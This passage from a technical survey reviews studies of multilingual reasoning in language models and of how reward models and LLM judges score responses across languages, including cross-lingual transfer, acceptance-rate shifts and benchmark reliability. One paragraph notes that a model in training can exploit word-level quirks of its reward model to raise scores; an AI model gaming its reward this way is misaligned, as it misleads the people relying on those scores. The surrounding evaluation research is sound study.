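| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 23.2 | 24.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Most of the gain from training in one language carries over to another. Training on Spanish improves French by 24.6 points, compared with 25.6 for training on French itself. Less carries over to Swahili, which gains 32.2 points from training on Swahili and 20.5 from Telugu, the next-best single language. Training on English adds the least of the rows shown in the table.

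Results on the 30 tasks outside the training set suggest that training in Bengali can improve a model's answers to Swahili questions almost as much as training in Swahili. On those tasks, Swahili training adds 7.4 points in Swahili and Bengali training adds 6.6, so Swahili training's lead drops from 11.7 points to 0.8. Much of the larger lead probably came from learning how the puzzles in the training set are worded in Swahili. Because the models mostly reasoned in English, even when the questions were in other languages, the table contains little evidence about reasoning traces in different languages.

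### Regressions that an average hides

Some of the trained models got much worse at tasks they had not practised. Dobler and colleagues tested them on PolyMath, a multilingual set of maths questions in four levels of difficulty. They grouped its lowest level with MGSM as easy maths and the other three levels as hard maths. They also tested tasks with English content, such as spelling English words backwards, with the instructions in various languages. These are the changes for Qwen3-4B, in percentage points, with the maths scores averaged over all the test languages:

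| Training language | Easy maths | Hard maths | English-content tasks, asked in English | English-content tasks, asked in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.5 | −4.2 | +2.2 | +6.8 |
| Swahili | +1.5 | −25.5 | −19.2 | +6.6 |
| Telugu | −1.0 | −18.5 | −13.6 | +5.1 |
| All eleven | +0.7 | −22.4 | +4.5 | +2.6 |

The Swahili-trained model improved on MGSM and on English-content tasks asked in Swahili, so testing it only on those would have missed its collapse elsewhere. Russian is not a low-resource language, yet training on it lowered the same model's hard-maths average by 27.9 points.

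Rewarding a model for reasoning in a particular language could also make it worse at maths. When trained on Swahili questions, Gemma-3-1B got much worse at easy maths with a bonus for reasoning in Swahili, but improved with a bonus for reasoning in English. Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern in Bengali but not in Swahili, so one model's result does not predict another's.

The researchers do not know what caused the regressions. Their training left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model (the $\beta$ term in the earlier formula), and they think including it might have reduced the regressions but also the gains. They also used one set of training parameters for every model and ran each configuration only once.

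### What accuracy misses

A second August 2026 study, from the Greek company Sophea AI, shows that the result of a single training run can be unreliable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions.

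That range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per method. The error bars in the previous section would not have shown this variation, because they measure uncertainty about the questions and the variation comes from training. Three runs of one model give only a rough idea of how large the variation is. Still, it is a good reason to trust Apple's averages over many runs more than any small difference between two of its models.

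Accuracy also doesn't show whether the fine-tuning achieved its aim, which was to make the model reason in the language of the question. Before fine-tuning, none of the Alibaba model's 1,000 traces on Greek questions was in Greek, and most mixed English with Greek words. Afterwards, the four released models reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of Greek questions and in English on English questions. This result varied little with the random seed. An early version wrote non-English traces for all 1,000 questions even when told to reason in English.

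One fine-tuned model matched its base model's accuracy of 72.9% with much shorter traces, typically 150 words instead of 1,010. Fine-tuned models did not always use fewer tokens than their base models, however, because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. The released Alibaba model used a third as many tokens as its base model, while OpenAI's used 1.6 times as many. For the same reason, a test that sets the same token limit for both languages cuts off Greek reasoning after less than half as many words as English.

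Formatting also distorted the scores. On maths, the released Alibaba model scored 83.3% and its base model 92.9%, but most of this gap arose because the released model often left out the final answer line that the prompt asked for. Among responses that included the line, the two models scored 95.8% and 96.0%. Those responses may have been to easier questions, so the true loss of ability could be larger than 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning on correct answers later cut the share of responses missing the line from 24% to 2.5%, and the model kept reasoning in Greek.

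Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no clear evidence that their model reasons worse in Greek than in English. When they used the same questions, kept the answer language fixed and changed only the language of the reasoning trace, scores differed by 1.4 points, which is well within chance. They too had believed for a while that the model reasoned worse in Greek, because it scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English questions were easier.

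The company is reporting on its own products, although the paper openly reports mistakes and losses of accuracy. The result is also narrow, because the training data had about 59,000 reasoning examples in Greek and the test was mostly school arithmetic and common sense. So it does not contradict the near-zero Swahili scores that Barua and colleagues found on competition problems with far less preparation.

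### Does the model misread the question?

The studies so far measure the gap between languages but don't explain it. One explanation is that models reason well enough but misunderstand the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, give the example of a Swahili problem about oranges. The model was visibly confused by the wording, overlooked that one orange was bad and got the answer wrong.

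They tested this explanation by removing the need to understand the question in its original language. The models they studied reason mostly in English whatever the prompt language. The researchers started each trace with "I understand the question as", followed by a trusted English translation, and let the model continue. On the easiest PolyMath questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. On a much harder level, it rose from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the model's 53.9% in English.

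To measure how much of the gap this explains, Kang and colleagues added a second intervention. They took the answer from the trace instead of the final response, in case the model had solved the problem and then garbled its reply. Let $S_0$ be the ordinary accuracy, $S_U$ the accuracy with the translation, $S_T$ the accuracy with the answer taken from the trace, and $S_{UT}$ the accuracy with both. The contribution of misunderstanding is the average benefit of the translation with and without the other change:

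$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\big]$$

For the easy Swahili questions, misunderstanding accounts for $\tfrac{1}{2}[(88.0 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 31.7)] \approx 58.6$ points, or 87% of the $96.5 - 29.3 = 67.2$ point gap to English. The same calculation for garbled replies gives about 2 points. The researchers had no direct way to measure the effect of reasoning, so they attributed the remaining 6 or so points to it.

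Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations into English correlated at 0.95 with how well it reasoned about questions in that language. Using a detector to flag likely misunderstandings and translating only those questions, about 20% of the total, raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when every question was translated. The method in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) trains the model itself to call a translator when needed, so it requires no separate detector.

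However, the models reasoned in English throughout, so the experiment could hardly have shown that they reason badly in Swahili. It shows that a Swahili question does little harm to English reasoning once the model interprets the question correctly. Misinterpretation explains less of the gap with English in high-resource languages. On the easy questions, the translation recovered only 1.6 of the 8.5 points separating German from English.

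### Or does the reasoning itself break down?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, ran the opposite experiment in May 2026. They left the question in English and used a prefix to change only the language of the trace. They also ran the version with a foreign question and English reasoning, so the two effects can be compared directly. These are Qwen3-4B's results on medium-difficulty PolyMath questions, where the low-resource languages are Swahili and Telugu:

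| Question | Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 53.6% |
| English | High-resource languages | 44.5% |
| Low-resource languages | English | 29.2% |
| English | Low-resource languages | 2.0% |

Changing the language of the question lowered accuracy by 24 points, while changing the language of the reasoning trace lowered it by 52. The model still got 62.4% of easy questions right when reasoning in low-resource languages, so it retained some ability to write solutions in Swahili or Telugu. Two DeepSeek models also did worst when they reasoned in these languages.

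To see where the traces went wrong, the researchers had one model write five English solutions to each problem and had GPT-5.4 turn each solution into a graph. The nodes are facts that the solution needs, such as "1000 − 250 = 750", and arrows run from each fact to the facts that depend on it. GPT-5.4 then looked for these facts in each trace. This gave each trace three scores: the share of the facts it established, the share of the arrows for which it had both facts in a workable order, and the share of its relevant mathematical moves that were harmful, such as wrong arithmetic or pointless repetition.

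| Trace language | Facts established | Dependencies kept | Harmful moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Telugu | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

In one Swahili trace, someone places a quarter of 1,000 items and then a third of the remainder. The trace correctly calculates the first 250 but omits the subtraction that leaves 750, and takes a third of 250 instead. An English-trained step judge would have to catch this kind of mistake, in which correct arithmetic is applied to the wrong number.

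A model scored the responses against English solutions, so unusual but valid methods could lose marks, and the Swahili scores could be too low if the model understands Swahili poorly. In a human check of 240 cases, the automatic scores were close to the human ones. People also agreed with GPT-5.4 on 90.1% of the moves it had labeled harmful. This agreement is high enough to accept the broad pattern, though perhaps not the exact figures.

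There is more reason to doubt the near-zero accuracy. Kang and colleagues, who allowed 32,768 tokens per response, tested the same model on English questions of the same difficulty. It scored 74.7%, compared with 53.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues set a limit that varied with difficulty, and responses in a follow-up run on Swahili and Telugu averaged about 7,100 tokens. A tight limit would lower every score, especially in languages that need more tokens per word.

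Many of the Swahili failures were also loops. In the follow-up run, the researchers stopped any trace that began to repeat itself and let the model try again. Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 35.2% in Swahili, but only from 8.0% to 8.8% in Telugu. Giving the model a list of the known quantities and formulas helped less on average. Reasoning breakdowns therefore include at least two problems, only one of which is fairly easy to detect and retry.

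The two explanations conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different traces. When a model reasons in English about a Swahili question, the main risk is that it misreads the question. When it has to reason in Swahili, the reasoning often fails even if the question is clear, at least until the model has had some training in reasoning in Swahili. The Apple and Greek results suggest that such training can remove much of the problem, but Apple's comparison left out the models that almost never reasoned in the required language to begin with.

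An English trace can misread a Swahili question in its first line and still be fluent, correct English after that. A step judge can detect the error only if it can interpret the Swahili question. When the trace is in Swahili, the judge has to follow the Swahili steps and detect missing facts and loops.

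## Testing whether a reward model picks the better answer in another language

The usual first test of a scorer in a new language is pairwise accuracy, which is how often it picks the better of two responses. The tester runs the scorer on the same pairs in English and in the other language. A reward model scores the two responses separately. An LLM judge takes both as input at once, and many judges favor either the first or the second position, so the tester runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. A judge that always picks the first response then scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

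A scorer's accuracy in another language should be compared with other results. Its accuracy on the English versions shows how much it loses in the other language, and the accuracy of a scorer trained in that language shows whether the tester has a better option. The accuracy of a rule based only on length shows how well a scorer could do while ignoring what the answers say. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about transfer partly because they chose different comparisons. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show whether scores are higher overall in one language, so that needs a separate test.

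### Asking people about the aligned model

A scorer can do well on fixed pairs and still work poorly for training, because a model in training may produce high-scoring responses unlike any in the test. The stronger test is to use the scorer to align a model, which means steering its outputs towards what people prefer, and then have people judge whether the outputs improved.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on summaries in six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and on dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. They first fine-tuned a multilingual model on example outputs in the target language. Then they aligned it through best-of-N or reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on human ratings in a different language. Finally, native or advanced speakers compared an output from the fine-tuned model with one from the aligned model, shown in random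 order, and picked the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the aligned model's output, so 50% means no improvement.

People rated only the English and Spanish outputs. These are some of the win rates, using reinforcement learning for the summaries and best-of-64 for the dialogue:

| Output | English-trained scorer | Spanish-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 61.4% | 58.7% |
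| Spanish summaries | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| English dialogue | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Spanish dialogue | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The foreign-language scorer did better than the same-language one for Spanish summaries and English dialogue. The best English summaries were chosen with a Vietnamese-trained scorer and had a 66.2% win rate. People made only 250 comparisons for each summary figure and 100 for each dialogue figure, so the standard errors are about 3 and 5 points, and any single difference could be chance. But two LLM judges, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, found the same kind of advantage on more examples. For Russian summaries chosen by best-of-64, the win rate was 70.7% with the English scorer and 63.6% with the Russian one when PaLM-2-L judged, and 70.2% and 63.0% when GPT-4 judged.

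The paper's headline win rate of more than 70% comes from using a Spanish reward model to improve English dialogue. Someone with an English reward model cares more about improving Spanish dialogue, where the human win rate was 52.0%, which is consistent with no improvement. PaLM-2-L put that win rate at 65.0%, even though it agreed with individual human choices in Spanish dialogue 62% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on such tasks. This gap is a good reason to keep human judges in the test.

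Wu and colleagues suggest that a foreign-language scorer can do better because every scorer picks up quirks from its training data, such as giving higher scores to certain words. A model writing in the scorer's language can learn to exploit these quirks, while a model writing in another language rarely produces those words. To check this, they predicted each scorer's scores from word counts alone, which explained 65% of the variation when scorers judged their own language and 63% when they judged another. The difference fits the explanation but is tiny. They also trained scorers on rating data machine-translated into the target language, which should bring the quirks back. The average win rate fell from 58.8% to 57.5%, though bad translation could also have caused the drop.

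Pairwise accuracy predicted these results poorly. On Spanish dialogue, the English scorer preferred the better response 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the length rule. For summaries, the rank correlation between the scorers' accuracy on human-rated examples and their win rates averaged only 0.1. The Vietnamese scorer that produced the best English summaries was barely more accurate in Vietnamese than always guessing the most common rating.

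### English preferences against their own translations

Hong and colleagues compared English-trained scorers with scorers trained in the target language. They gathered 86,000 preference pairs from English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version, starting once from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and once from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and tested it on translations of RewardBench, a standard English set of response pairs. The paper summarises the advantage of English training as 3 to 4% on average. In percentage points it was:

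| Test language | Llama, all categories | Llama, chat | Llama, reasoning | Qwen, all categories | Qwen, chat | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 | +2.6 | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +7.6 | +9.4 | +3.2 | +6.1 | +3.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +0.2 | +12.9 | +4.3 | +2.3 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −14.0 | +26.7 | +2.8 | −11.1 | +16.9 |

The other two categories are safety and a set of harder chat questions. Most of the advantage comes from the reasoning category. Without it, the average advantage falls from 4.8 to 1.7 points for Llama and from 3.2 to 1.2 for Qwen. In Chinese chat, the English-trained scorers were much worse.

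The Llama scorer trained on Chinese got only 52.6% of the reasoning pairs right, which is close to guessing. Machine translation may have damaged the training examples; it seems unlikely that Chinese itself is a bad language for learning to judge reasoning. The result is good evidence against translating English preferences before training. It is only weak evidence about collecting new preferences, because the experiment included no scorer trained on Chinese speakers' preferences about Chinese text.

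The researchers have their own explanation, based on the models' internal representations. They fed each scorer the same passage in five languages and stacked the five resulting vectors into a matrix. They then calculated

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of its content lies along each of five directions, largest first. A value near 1 means that the five vectors point almost the same way, so the model has lost most of what distinguished the languages. English-trained scorers stayed closest to the original model, and Korean-trained ones collapsed the most. On this account, a multilingual model already represents many languages and tasks well, and English training disturbs that knowledge least.

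This is a correlation, and poor translations could cause both the collapse and the low accuracy. One could also have predicted the opposite, since a model that scores only content might represent the same passage similarly in every language.

Hong and colleagues then aligned a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses that the scorer has already chosen. The English scorers raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points and did at least as well as the target-language scorers in all four languages. The Spanish dialogue result above is a reason for caution here, because an LLM judged these comparisons.

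### The gap between English and 23 other languages

The main evidence against transfer comes from *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). It translated about 2,870 RewardBench pairs into each of 23 languages and tested more than 20 LLM judges and trained reward models. All of them did worse overall in these languages than in English. LLM judges scored 3 points lower on average, and trained reward models scored more than 8 points lower, with the largest drop above 13.

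The team reports that it translated RewardBench with Google Translate, had people evaluate the output, and removed items that do not survive translation, such as requests for rhymes or corrections of English grammar. Native speakers chose between responses in a sample of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish items, and their choices matched the English labels 80% to 87% of the time before this refinement and 94% to 98% after. Part of that rise came from talking to the annotators, who had often preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, so the later figures are not an independent check. Later papers describe the benchmark more loosely. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual judges, calls it a translated version of RewardBench, and *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes it as naive machine translation.

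For the ten best scorers, accuracy fell on average by about 6 points in chat, hard chat and safety but only about 2 in reasoning. Changes varied widely between scorers. The reward model URM Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points in chat and 6.6 in reasoning, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6 in chat and gained 0.8 in reasoning.

The reasoning category consists of maths problems and programming tasks in languages such as Python and Rust. Code and formulas look much the same after translation, so a scorer may be able to judge many of these pairs without understanding the surrounding words. The small drop in this category therefore doesn't show that scorers can follow an argument in Korean. The same applies to the large reasoning gains in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

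Translation quality also accounts for some of the gap. Replacing Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker open translation model, changed accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which is as large as the average loss for LLM judges.

A scorer can keep the same accuracy in two languages and still change its mind about individual items. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs in English and on 80 in Indonesian. If it errs on the same 20 pairs, its choices match on all 100. If it errs on different ones, they match on only 60. Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

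$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs with matching choices and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, which is one half if the order of the responses is random. Kappa is therefore 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. No scorer averaged 1, and accurate scorers were not always consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% versus 71.8%), but its choices changed more between languages. Most disagreements were in chat, where the better response is more a matter of taste.

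### Questions that English tests leave out

A translated English test cannot contain problems that arise only in other languages. Son and colleagues included some of these in MM-Eval. For example, a judge might have to choose a response that stays in one language over one with stray foreign words, or recognise which words rhyme. The benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, plus a separate set for comparing score levels. *M-Prometheus* describes it as mostly native-speaker data, but only the chat and linguistics subsets, which total 894 pairs, fit that description. The other subsets start from translated questions, and models wrote most of the responses.

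Twelve scorers averaged 68.9%. Their accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English by 12.8% in linguistics and 18.4% in safety, but in reasoning they did better in low-resource languages. The researchers attribute this to how they made the pairs. Qwen2.5-72B wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions in the language of the question, and its wrong answers were persuasive in high-resource languages but often obviously broken in low-resource ones. A scorer that can spot endlessly repeating text would do well on the low-resource pairs but might still miss a subtle mistake.

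This problem affects any test that samples its wrong answers from a model. The tester can reduce it by having people translate the same flawed solutions and checking that the flaws are still there. Accuracy on a model's own output is still worth knowing, since that is what the scorer will score in practice, but it should not be used to compare languages.

Son and colleagues also checked which benchmark best predicts how useful a reward model is. Five reward models each chose among 32 solutions to competition maths problems in many languages. Their ranking on MM-Eval explained 85% of the variation in how well they chose, while RewardBench and M-RewardBench explained almost none. Five reward models are too few to be conclusive, though the next study found something similar with a larger number.

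### When the right answer depends on the culture

All the translated tests assume that the better response in English is also better in other languages. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for advice on whether to open a present in front of the person who gave it. If the polite answer differs between two countries, a reward model that scores the same response higher in both languages is wrong in one of them, even though its scores are consistent.

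*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of cultural awareness that covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four domains: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. The model being tested must pick the one suitable response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The researchers produced the unsuitable responses by giving models reference material about the wrong culture. The general-purpose model Qwen3-235B did best, averaging 76.5%, and the best trained reward model averaged 73.0%. Scores were highest on safety and lowest on values.

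The researchers then edited responses to see what the scores depended on. One edit changed the cultural fact, while the others removed the name of the culture, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. The best scorers were most sensitive to the changed fact, while weaker ones were more sensitive to the superficial edits. A model trained with a weaker scorer might therefore raise its score just by mentioning the right country.

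In a further experiment, copies of the same language model were each trained with one of 17 reward models, then given three tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench scores. CARB should predict these tests better because it is a cultural benchmark. The results also depend on GPT-4o's grading for two of the three tests. Even so, M-RewardBench has failed to predict results in both maths and culture, so its ranking is a weak basis for choosing a scorer.

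Before testing, the tester should separate items that have the same right answer everywhere from items whose answer may vary by culture. People who live in the culture should label the second group afresh, because a scorer that picks the right local answer would be marked wrong wherever the translated English label differs. For questions of value, the tester should also record how many of these labelers disagreed.

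### Judges from 2025 and 2026

*mR3* introduces a family of judges trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper compares them with R3, an earlier family trained only on English, and with the untrained base models. These are the results for the versions built on Qwen3-14B:

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
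|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| R3, English training | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| mR3, 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |

English training improved scores in English but barely in other languages, while multilingual training improved both. At 4 billion parameters, multilingual training raised the M-RewardBench score by 3.1 points and English training raised it by 0.1. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because R3 learned from only 4,000 to 14,000 examples. The English-trained 14-billion-parameter judge scores 2.9 points lower on M-RewardBench than on the English original, about the same as the average loss that Gureja and colleagues found for LLM judges.

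Higher pairwise accuracy in the judge again did not guarantee a better model after alignment. The mR3 paper aligned two models with DPO, one using its own judge and the other using Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, which scores 10 points lower on MM-Eval. The mR3 judge produced the better model on maths and general knowledge. But on open-ended instructions in 23 languages, with GPT-4.1-mini picking the winners, the win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with Nemotron.

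Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, extended the pairwise test to questions about images and charts. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has over 60,000 pairs in 25 languages. They added Kazakh, noting that M-RewardBench had no low-resource languages. On the half of the benchmark with independent labels, GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Most of the 22 judges scored lowest in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, averaged 68.8% over all languages but 62.0% in Kazakh. GPT-5 supplied the labels for the other half, which covers charts, so accuracy there measures agreement with GPT-5.

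Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and responses. When the researchers used two weaker translators instead, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. The ranking of the judges they retested stayed the same, but the larger drop, 10.7 points, exceeds Qwen3-VL-32B's deficit in Kazakh.

The averages also hide judges whose verdicts depend heavily on the order of the responses. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 61.9% overall, but its accuracy differed by 36 points depending on which response came first. Laskar and colleagues also counted a verdict as wrong if their program could not parse it, so a score below 50%, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 40.8%, may partly reflect bad formatting. Testers should report unparseable verdicts separately for each language.

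### How far the two cases conflict

Much of the disagreement between Hong and colleagues and Gureja and colleagues comes from their using different comparisons. In Hong and colleagues' tests of existing reward models, ArmoRM, which was trained on English, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. They call this strong transfer because it is far above chance, while Gureja and colleagues would call it a large gap. Both groups can be right, because a reward model trained on English can lose 20 points in Chinese and still beat one trained on machine-translated Chinese.

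The tasks differ too. Wu and colleagues studied summaries and everyday dialogue, and trained their reward models on ratings of the same kind of text. M-RewardBench covers chat, code, maths and safety, and many of the scorers tested on it are general-purpose.

The results are mixed on whether training data in other languages helps. Accuracy fell when Hong and colleagues replaced English examples with translations, but rose when the mR3 team trained on many languages together, including English. The simplest reading is that good multilingual data helps when added to English data, and that bad translations of English data are a poor substitute for it. An experiment with the same number of examples in each condition, labelled by native speakers, would test this directly.

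An English-trained scorer is therefore a sensible first choice for best-of-N in high-resource languages, provided the tester checks it on the actual task. There is much less evidence for low-resource languages, and the pairwise results for Kazakh and for MM-Eval's low-resource languages are mostly discouraging, with GPT-5 as the main exception. None of these studies had speakers of a low-resource language compare a model aligned with an English scorer against the same model without that alignment.

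## Testing whether a score means the same in every language

A scorer can rank every pair of responses in the same language correctly and still be unusable with a single threshold for all languages. In the pencil example, the flawed Swahili trace scored 0.68 and the correct English one 0.65, so any threshold high enough to reject the flawed trace also rejects the correct one. Pairwise accuracy cannot detect this difference in scoring between languages, because it only compares responses within one language.

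Testing for such a shift requires parallel items, as the pairwise test does, but the tester scores each response on its own and compares its scores across languages. The tester should report the average score in each language and the acceptance rate at the threshold the operator plans to use. Good and bad responses need separate acceptance rates, because accepting more bad responses is a different fault from rejecting more good ones.

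### Identical responses in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on eight evaluators. Four were LLM judges, which graded responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric in the language of the response. The other four were reward models, which saw only the question and the response. Each evaluator scored 400 responses in each of 23 languages, all of them the worse response from a RewardBench or M-RewardBench pair. The researchers chose the worse responses because their scores were more spread out. To average reward models with different scales, they standardised each model's scores. Some of the averages are:

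| Language | LLM judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | +0.21 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores spanned about half a point across languages. Both kinds of evaluator tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. For reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's average score and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The pattern was weaker for the judges, and Indonesian was a clear exception to it for the reward models.

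None of the 23 languages is low-resource by the classification the paper uses, which puts even Hindi and Arabic in the high-resource group. Extending the trend to Swahili or Telugu is therefore a guess. Translation could also account for part of the shift. M-RewardBench's creators used Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work. If translation lessened a flaw in a bad response, the translated version deserved a higher score. The reward models gave English, the only untranslated language, the lowest average score.

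### How 23% becomes 67%

For each reward model and task category, the researchers set one threshold at the median score across languages, so that about half of all responses passed. They then measured the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates. This gap averaged 43.0 points in hard chat, 36.9 in safety, 33.8 in ordinary chat and 20.1 in reasoning. It reached 34 points even among languages where pairwise accuracy was above 95%.

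One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, gave these results in the safety category:

| | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 93% | 87% |
| Acceptance rate | 23% | 67% |

The second row shows that 44 more of every 100 responses pass in Ukrainian than in English. A tester who looked only at the first row would miss this gap and conclude that the scorer works nearly as well in Ukrainian as in English. (The paper gives 43 points as the largest gap, apparently because that figure is an average over four reward models.) If the scores in each language follow a bell curve of the same width, the threshold lies 0.74 standard deviations above the English average and 0.44 below the Ukrainian one, so the Ukrainian average is about 1.2 standard deviations higher.

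One of the questions was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better response challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. The reward model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it gave the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the worse response passed only in Ukrainian.

Every response in this test was the worse of its pair, so each acceptance is in some sense a mistake. Not all of these mistakes are dangerous, because the safety category also includes harmless questions that sound risky, and the worse response to one of those may be a needless refusal. The gap between languages also depends on the threshold. If an operator accepted only the top 5% of responses, the gap could be much smaller in percentage points, though the ratio between languages might be larger.

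### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

One might expect a model to give lower scores in languages it handles badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reverse happens because a model that is unsure what good Hindi looks like applies a looser standard to it. They measured uncertainty as the language model's total surprise at the text of a response:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

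Here $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of the response and $c$ is the instruction. Languages with a higher average total tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the four reward models combined and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each one separately.

However, uncertainty does not account for the whole shift. When the researchers added language to total surprise as a predictor of scores, the prediction improved in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task category. Even within a single language, the link between surprise and score differed between reward models. In hard chat, one reward model gave higher scores to more surprising responses in all 23 languages, while another gave them lower scores in all 23.

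The measure is also questionable. For one model, total surprise averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but surprise per token was about 34 in both. That implies roughly 280 tokens for the Hebrew text and 110 for the English, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of tokens. A reward model that favored longer token sequences could produce the same correlation. The per-token value of 34 is suspicious too, because guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in that model's vocabulary would give about 11.8.

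Measures that do not use token probabilities give better evidence of a link between uncertainty and high scores. The researchers asked two LLM judges for five judgments each of every response and measured how much the five differed in meaning. The judgments varied more in the languages the judges scored higher, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. It is reasonable to conclude that the two go together across languages, but the experiments don't show that one causes the other.

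### Newer judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. The average scores of the most and least favored languages differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points, and their acceptance rates by 14.0 to 32.7 percentage points. Hindi and Hebrew were again near the top.

In August 2026, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban tested more recent judges in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, scored the results of 55 software tasks from 0 to 100, with prompts in eight languages. The paper ranks judges by how high the scores they give are, so its top judge is the most generous, not necessarily the most accurate. GPT-4o was the most generous in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini was in the other five languages. GPT-4o scored the same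 work 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

Changing the language can therefore move one judge's scale by tens of points relative to another's. The experiment compares these judges only with each other, so it cannot show whether all of them are too generous in Swahili. GPT-5.4 scored Swahili 8.4 points higher, and English 7.4 points lower, than its overall average and the other judges' scores would predict. Both figures are within the paper's error margin of about 10 points.

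### What a low kappa means

The best-known evidence that judges are inconsistent across languages comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), which uses a different statistic, Fleiss' kappa. Fu and Liu gave five judges parallel answers in 25 languages, covering reading questions, school maths, translation, dialogue and summaries. They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the figures in their results table average 0.24 when the judges answered yes or no and 0.17 when they gave grades from 1 to 5.

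Fleiss' kappa extends the Cohen's kappa of the previous section to more than two languages. It treats the judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate person:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

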